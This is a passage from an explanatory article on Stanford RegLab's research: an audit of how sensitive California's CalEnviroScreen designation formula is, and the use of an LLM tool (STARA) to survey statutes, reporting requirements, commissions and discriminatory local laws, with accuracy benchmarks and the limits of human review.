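2. It averaged the ranks within four categories: exposure to pollution, environmental effects such as nearby cleanup sites, sensitive populations, and socioeconomic factors.
3. It combined exposure and environmental effects into a pollution score, giving environmental effects half weight, and averaged the other two categories into a population score.
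4. It multiplied the pollution score by the population score.

The last step, multiplying the two scores, affects which tracts make the cutoff. Huynh and colleagues describe a tract that scores 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population and narrowly misses the cutoff with a product of 39.56. Another tract scores 6.5 and 6.1 and makes it with 39.65. If OEHHA averaged the two scores instead, the more polluted tract would rank higher, with 6.75 to the other's 6.3.

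Percentile ranks also understate how far extreme tracts are from the rest. On a typical measure, the tract at the 99th percentile is 2.6 standard deviations above the one at the 80th, while the 80th is only 0.6 above the 60th. The two gaps are about the same size when measured in percentile ranks.

### One tract in six could change status

The researchers varied three choices: how to put the measures on a common scale, whether to multiply or average them, and which health measures to include. Across all combinations, 16.1 percent of tracts changed designation at least once. Each change had a smaller effect on its own. Replacing percentile ranks with standardized scores, for example, switched 5.3 percent. But only a quarter of tracts get the designation, and a tract near the cutoff could move by 44 percentile ranks depending on the version. Nobody can say which version is right, because environmental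 disadvantage has no known true value to compare the scores with.

With help from three research assistants, Ouyang tested whether finer data, from census block groups, on poverty, unemployment, education, language and housing costs would change the results. He replaced each tract's figures with population-weighted averages from the block groups inside it and ran the formula again. No public dataset gave the state's housing measure for block groups, so he built an approximation, which had a correlation of 0.95 with the original at tract level. The switch changed the designation of 1.9 percent of tracts, and adding it to the main analysis raised the total from 16.1 to 16.5 percent. The resolution of the data mattered much less than the choice of formula. But because the block group figures were averaged back into tracts, the test could not show how many poor block groups go unnoticed inside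 better-off tracts.

The team compared tracts just above the cutoff with tracts just below it, which should be similar in most other ways, to estimate how much funding a designation brings. Designation raised funding by 104 percent (95 percent interval 62 to 145). For the 2,007 designated tracts, this came to $2.08 billion over four years, or about $1 million each. The percentage estimate held up under several other methods near the cutoff, but the total is less certain because it applies the same percentage to tracts far above the cutoff.

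Each version of the formula also favors different people. Adding cancer or kidney disease to the health measures makes low birth weight count for less. Low birth weight is especially common among Black infants, so this change disadvantages tracts with large Black populations. The tool measures asthma by emergency room visits, which undercounts immigrants who rarely use emergency rooms. Using survey data on chronic lung disease instead would include more tracts where at least 30 percent of residents were born abroad.

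Someone inside the agency could choose weights, health measures and methods that favor or hurt a political party. Huynh and colleagues used a computer to search for the choices that would have the largest effect in each direction. These choices could raise the number of designated tracts in one party's districts by 39 percent or cut it by 34 percent. The researchers had no evidence that anyone had done this. The state is open about its methods, which gives some protection because outsiders can rebuild the score and ask about any odd choice.

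### More models, more tracts

Huynh and colleagues' main technical remedy is to designate any tract that qualifies under at least one of several reasonable models. CalEPA did something like this in 2022, when it let tracts designated under the previous version keep their status. By the team's measure, that decision cut the model's sensitivity by 40.7 percent, and adding the team's alternative model would bring the reduction to 71 percent.

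The extra model would add about 10 percent more tracts to share the same money, so each would get about 9 percent less on average. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for sparing borderline neighborhoods an all-or-nothing result that depends on a technicality. But combining models this way only adds tracts, which reduces funding for the neediest ones too. Huynh and colleagues also suggest tiered funding, or a lottery weighted by score and uncertainty, which would deal with the sharp cutoff more directly.

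### The state's response

Laura August, a program manager at OEHHA, said the agency took the criticism seriously, according to Piedmont Exedra. August and other state scientists published a defense of the tool in late 2025, arguing that its methods "prioritize generalizability, dissemination, and utilization without sacrificing accuracy". The case for simplicity is reasonable, because residents can understand a percentile rank more easily than a standardized score, but the claim about accuracy is hard to assess with nothing to check the score against.

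Version 5.0, released in July 2026, added diabetes and small sources of toxic air pollution, such as gas stations, for a total of 23 measures. It also used newer tract boundaries. The final score is still the pollution score times the population score (Source Cooperative, 2026).

OEHHA said in its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) that changes to the model's weights or structure were "not feasible" for this version, and that it would revisit the model when it considers climate data for version 6.0.

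Scores remained volatile between versions 4.0 and 5.0, with 183 tracts moving by more than 30 percentile points. The online map now flags such tracts. Reyes-Velarde (2026) reported in *Why S.F. neighborhoods are up in arms over new environmental rankings* that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top quarter in the January draft but not in the final version. After complaints from Bayview-Hunters Point during public review, OEHHA found that the draft had left out some diesel emissions and put a hazardous waste site in the wrong place.

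Commenters also objected to low scores in East Palo Alto and North Fair Oaks, where City Systems had worked on garage homes. Some asked for block group data, but Ouyang's test suggests that finer data would change few designations unless the state also designated individual block groups.

Huynh, now at Johns Hopkins University, has since moved toward a more radical position. The Upstream Evidence Project (2026), which Huynh directs, argued in an August 2026 letter to CalEPA that no composite score should be the sole basis for designation. Money for clean water should go to places with contaminated water, whatever their air is like. This would make the purpose of each grant clearer, but it would require a cutoff for every measure and could miss places that suffer moderately from many problems, which CalEnviroScreen was designed to find.

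### Homes missing from the permit records

Official data can also miss what a policy is meant to change. In *Not (Officially) in My Backyard* (2025), Nathanael Jo, Andrea Vallebueno, Ouyang and Ho counted detached accessory dwelling units (ADUs) in San José, including those without permits. They used a computer vision model to search overhead images, and people checked a sample of parcels. Owners legally built about 291 detached ADUs from 2016 to 2020, according to Housing Solutions Lab's *Using Remote Sensing to Estimate the Population of Unpermitted ADUs* (2024). The team estimated that owners built another 1,045 without permits, give or take 226. Unpermitted units were more common in diverse, dense and overcrowded neighborhoods, according to the American Planning Association's *Not (Officially) in My Backyard*. A city that judged its ADU reforms by permits alone would count only about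 a fifth of the new units, and might mistake a rise in permit applications for a rise in building.

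## Using language models to search the law, 2025 to 2026

Governments can lose track of what their own laws contain. In 1982 the U.S. Justice Department began counting federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000. In 2024 a civil grand jury in San Francisco urged the city to reduce its number of commissions, and found that nobody had a complete list of them. Lawyers use the term "statutory survey" for a list of every provision in a body of law that meets a given description. Making one by hand means reading thousands of provisions, and a keyword search finds only those that use the expected words.

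RegLab built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to do this with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, classify and write it. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues describe the tool in *What Is the Law?*, a technical paper that thanks Ouyang for comments but does not list him as an author. He is an author of *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief about STARA's use in San Francisco, and of RegLab's later studies of state and local law.

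### From a legal code to a list

Statutes are hard for a language model to read because the meaning of a line often depends on words somewhere else. One paragraph of federal law consists of a phrase that begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved". It is an item in a list, and the sentence that introduces the list orders the President to send Congress a reorganization plan within 120 days. A model that saw only the paragraph could not tell that it was part of a mandatory report. STARA deals with this in the first two of its five steps:

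1. A program splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one sits in the hierarchy. It then merges or divides them into pieces of about 1,000 words. Pieces under 100 words often lacked context, and the model read pieces over 2,000 words less reliably.
2. The program attaches headings, definitions, cross-referenced text and the opening or closing words of any sentence that runs across several units. If section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines a term for Chapter 41, the definition goes with every piece of that chapter that uses the term.
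3. The user describes what to look for, and an LLM expands the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter usually cuts the code to several thousand candidates, though the user can turn it off and search everything.
4. An LLM compares each candidate with the criteria, marks it relevant or irrelevant, gives reasons and extracts details, such as the penalty for a crime.
5. People check the results and merge duplicates, which STARA does not do by itself.

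Surani and colleagues tested this on federal crimes. The fullest earlier survey had listed 1,469 provisions, and STARA found 99.8 percent of them plus 514 more. In a random sample of 50 results, 49 defined crimes. Much of that precision came from the second step. With only raw text, 58 percent of the model's results defined crimes. Better instructions raised this to 76 percent, and adding the missing parts of split sentences raised it to 96 percent.

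Even the full system described the offense, its severity and its penalty completely and correctly for only 76 percent of sampled provisions, so a lawyer would still have to read the statute. The 99.8 percent figure is probably slightly too high, because the earlier survey relied on stock phrases and STARA's filter uses keywords, so both could miss the same unusually worded crime.

Gemini Deep Research, the best of the three commercial tools tested, found only 282 crimes. But its makers designed it to summarize some documents, not to list every match, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

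### Checking the Labor Department's answers

These tests covered one code at a time. A survey of all 50 states is harder because each legislature words the same idea differently. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes an annual comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which takes a team of attorneys over six months to prepare. Emaan Hariri and Ho turned it into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 of its yes-or-no questions to STARA and two commercial tools. One question was whether a state can recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. Ouyang was the third of the paper's four authors.

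The commercial tools came from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the legal research services. The researchers also included the best result from an earlier test of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages that look relevant and an LLM answers from them. The table shows how each tool scored against the department's answers. Low precision means that many of a tool's yes answers were wrong, and low recall means that it missed many correct yes answers.

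| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best earlier RAG system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the official answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, reporting that 49 states offer an alternative way to calculate a worker's eligibility when the department had found 38. The LexisNexis tool answered yes too rarely, and its answers to 12 of 24 questions changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. The comparison was not quite even, because Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters and the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that normally accompanies each question. A lawyer using the product would face the same limit, but it explains some of the gap.

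The last row of the table exists because the official answers were incomplete. STARA answered yes 181 times where the department's tables implied no. The researchers read the statutes and concluded that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. Many concerned when a state lets people keep benefits it overpaid them, such as in cases of financial hardship or agency error. A legal aid lawyer who trusted the department's tables might tell a client to repay money that the state would have let them keep. The tables had nine omissions for Michigan across 31 questions.

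Whether some of the 135 count depends on definitions. For example, the department lists states that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business, and STARA added five. Maryland and Vermont had active programs, California and Washington had only laws that would allow one, and Minnesota had a similar program under another name.

STARA also missed 69 provisions that the department had found. About a third of these came from two questions, where the keyword filter had probably excluded provisions with unusual wording. Others were in regulations, which STARA did not search.

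RegLab researchers built STARA, helped build the benchmark and settled the disputed answers, so the 92 percent figure warrants some caution. They reviewed cases where STARA disagreed with the department, so they would have missed any error that both made. They also corrected only STARA's score, though this probably doesn't change the ranking. Even if Westlaw's tool had answered yes in all 135 corrected cases, its accuracy would have risen by about eight points, to 66 percent.

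Success with unemployment law may not carry over to zoning, the subject of Ouyang's earlier work on garages and backyard homes. Sara Bronin, a law professor who built the National Zoning Atlas, disputes recent claims that AI understands zoning codes as well as people do, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bronin on Keeping AI in its Zone* (2026). She points to the codes' length, inconsistencies and problems of interpretation. A researcher can often find out whether a state has a certain program from one provision, but finding out what a family may build on its lot requires combining many rules, and missing a single exception can make the answer wrong.

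### San Francisco's commissions and reports

In November 2024, San Francisco voters ordered a review of the city's commissions, and the City Attorney's Office used STARA to help identify them in nearly 16 million words of municipal codes and resolutions. STARA found all 111 commissions that the city already knew of in those texts, and 33 more. The search took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents in computing. Surani and colleagues estimate that a person would need one to two working days, based on a trial in which two city employees found 60 and 86 percent of the known commissions in the sections they searched. A complete list matters more to the city than saving a day or two of a lawyer's time, because officials can't consider merging or abolishing commissions they don't know about.

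The list went to a task force. The Board of Supervisors declined to pursue the task force's initial report, which critics said had exceeded its mandate, partly by reducing oversight powers. SFist (2026) reported that the board voted 6–4 in May 2026 to cut 43 commissions.

The second search was for reports that the law requires city departments to write. STARA found 528, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). About 177 of the requirements dated from 2000 or earlier. The count slightly overstates the growth since then because it leaves out any older requirements that the city had already repealed, though Surani and colleagues say in their brief that such repeals were rare.

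The city could amend 488 of the 528 reporting requirements by ordinance. After consulting departments, City Attorney David Chiu proposed in June 2025 to delete 140 and modify 34, which together made up 36 percent of the amendable requirements and 33 percent of the total. The easy choices included a requirement that the public works director report every two years on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks. Chiu's office did not propose changing the other 64 percent of amendable requirements, including reports on how the city spends bond money.

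The ordinance ran to 362 pages, and a year later the supervisors had trouble reading it. Waldron (2026) reports in *San Francisco supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* that Angela Calvillo, the board's clerk, said at a committee meeting that the official summary omitted some changes and that she and a colleague could not always tell what the ordinance was changing. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand the text. She agreed that most of the changes removed outdated or cumbersome rules, but thought others needed a closer look, including one on whether the city should still compare women's pay with men's.

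The board postponed its vote on June 30, 2026, then passed the ordinance 7–4 in July despite objections to changes to surveillance reports, among other things (Mission Local, 2026). Melgar voted no. The San Francisco Public Press reported criticism that the public had little part in the process.

That criticism is partly fair. Departments know best how long a report takes to write, but they also have the most to gain from dropping one that embarrasses them. The people who read a report, or might need it in a dispute, are harder to find and consult. Separate votes would have helped, because the pay comparison deserved its own debate, unlike the newspaper racks.

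### Reports in fifty states

In July 2026 RegLab described a much larger search of 500 million words of statutes from all 50 states. Emily Robitschek, Ananya Karthik, Gabe Malek, Ouyang and Ho wrote the study, *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*. Their AI system scanned every provision for reporting requirements, commissions and fees. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026), the team had tested the tool in San Francisco, and it checked the California results against the legislature's tracker of reports. The California check is useful evidence, but the unemployment benchmark suggests that accuracy could vary among states that word their laws differently.

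California had five times as many reporting requirements in 2025 as in 2000. In Maryland, reading all the reports could take up to 14 weeks, one week longer than the legislative session. The study also tested the common complaint that Democratic states are more bureaucratic. They do have more reporting requirements than Republican states, but the difference is small compared with the number that both have.

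RegLab worked with three state governments on what to do about this:

- In Maryland, it estimated the costs and benefits of reports at four agencies, which named 20 percent as candidates for elimination or merger.
- In California, it collected figures on how often people download reports. The state is using the data to turn paper reports into online dashboards where it can.
- In New York, it gave the governor's office a dataset of requirements for agency staff to review. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered agencies to carry out a "regulatory reset", removing outdated requirements, burdensome fees, and obsolete reports and commissions.

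New York law still requires a report on action against "subversive" teachers, under a Red Scare measure that the Supreme Court found unconstitutional in 1967.

Cost is the main argument for cutting reports. One report took 3,500 staff hours and more than $870,000 to produce. But others take a few hours and attract thousands of views, so the number of required reports is a poor measure of the burden. Download figures are also an imperfect measure of a report's value. A report with ten readers may be worth its cost if one of them is an auditor, and an agency that has to publish its overtime spending may control that spending better even if nobody reads the report.

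Unfiled reports are the most ambiguous evidence. Agencies may never have completed 30 percent of California's ongoing reports. At the federal level, Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports that agencies had to make public, and found only 42 on the government's official site. If nobody missed a report, it may have been unnecessary, or the agency could have ignored the law without the legislature noticing, in which case repeal would excuse the failure. To tell which, someone has to ask why the legislature wanted each report and whether that reason still holds.

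RegLab's model statute would make each future reporting requirement expire unless lawmakers renewed it. Agencies would put reports in a digital repository, and the state would track costs and benefits. Automatic expiry shifts the work to people who want to keep a report, which seems fair for most paperwork but is riskier for reports that protect people with little influence over the legislature.

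Ouyang joined RegLab as a research manager. The June 2025 brief called him senior research manager, and the article on this study calls him a research director. The article quotes Ho, Malek and New York officials but not Ouyang. In the brief, he and seven co-authors wrote that human judgment has a "critical role" in legal reform, and that crude use of off-the-shelf AI for it is "bound to result in serious shortcomings". The brief covers accuracy and human review in legal work but not AI safety more broadly.

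### Local laws that discriminate in plain words

The last search was for laws that might embarrass a city. On September 8, 2026, Dan Bateyko, Yasmine Mabene, Ouyang and Ho published *Making Local Law Legible*, a policy brief listed in Stanford HAI's *Government, Public Administration*. The project behind it covered about 9 million sections of law from 9,623 cities, counties and towns, which are home to roughly three quarters of the U.S. population, according to Stanford RegLab's *Hidden in Plain Text*.

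The team first used LLMs to find laws that mention any of eight protected categories, such as race, sex or disability, and treat people in that category differently. Stand-ins for a category, such as English-only rules, also counted. The team then grouped the laws by the LLMs' explanations for choosing them. Towns often copy laws from one another, so grouping by text would have put together ordinances that can be nearly identical except for one discriminatory clause. Finally, the team removed groups of laws that were unlikely to be discriminatory, such as accommodations for disabled people.

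An LLM answered five questions about each remaining law, including whether it explicitly excludes a group and whether it serves as a remedy for past discrimination. Finally, an LLM judged each law under two prompts. If both judgments found a violation of the Fourteenth Amendment or federal antidiscrimination law, the law became high priority. If the judgments differed, or both were unsure, it became medium priority. Nearly 10,000 laws went to human review.

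Readers need little legal training to spot many of the results. The charter of Liberty, Missouri, divides the city into wards with equal numbers of "free white male inhabitants". In Sturgis, Michigan, certain licensed businesses may not let "known prostitutes, homosexuals, vagrants" frequent their premises. Memphis's charter still calls for separate schools for "white and colored children", 72 years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The most widespread type of provision bars noncitizens from business licenses. Stanford RegLab's *Cluster Atlas* reports such provisions in about 500 jurisdictions with 16 million residents. A related San Francisco rule requires everyone working on a public works contract to be a citizen.

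The models were much better at the early step of flagging differential treatment than at the later step of choosing high-priority laws. *Appendix for Hidden in Plain Text* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, correctly flagged differential treatment in 98.3 percent of test provisions. Among 306 laws that people had also rated, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 88 percent of the high-priority ones, but only 46.6 percent of the laws it labeled high-priority were correctly labeled. At that rate, a city attorney would have to read about 189 of those laws to find 88 that were high-priority. GPT 5.1 was more selective, and 63.7 percent of its high-priority labels were correct, but it found only 55.2 percent of the high-priority laws.

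For a reading list, it is better to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer laws, because a reader can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed law may stay on the books for decades. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a tool that repealed laws automatically, or in a ranking of the most discriminatory cities. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) warns that a flag does not make a law unconstitutional, and that a qualified expert still has to analyze it. An old provision may remain in a code long after a higher law has overridden it or officials have stopped enforcing it. Stanford HAI's headline for the project, "AI Legal Review Says Millions Live Under Discriminatory Local Laws", is true of the text of the codes but implies more about daily life than the search could show.

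Auditing an algorithm for bias usually requires measuring its results, whereas a law that says "white male" can be identified from its text. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, describes a federal lawsuit over Meta's housing ads, in which algorithms disproportionately sent ads for majority-Black zip codes to Black users. To detect this pattern, an investigator needs to know who saw which ads and may have to estimate those users' race. RegLab also had to rerun the CalEnviroScreen formula in its audit to see which neighborhoods gained or lost.

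The search tool itself needs an audit. If a model detects racial language more reliably than religious language, its list will make religious discrimination look rarer than it is. Only about eight of the 259 provisions in the project's validation set (3.1 percent) concerned religion, too few to tell whether the model has this bias.

The method can also miss laws that exclude people without naming them. East Palo Alto's old minimum lot size for backyard homes mentioned no group, so a search for protected categories would probably have missed it. To find out whom such a rule excludes, someone still has to go through the lots and see who lives there.
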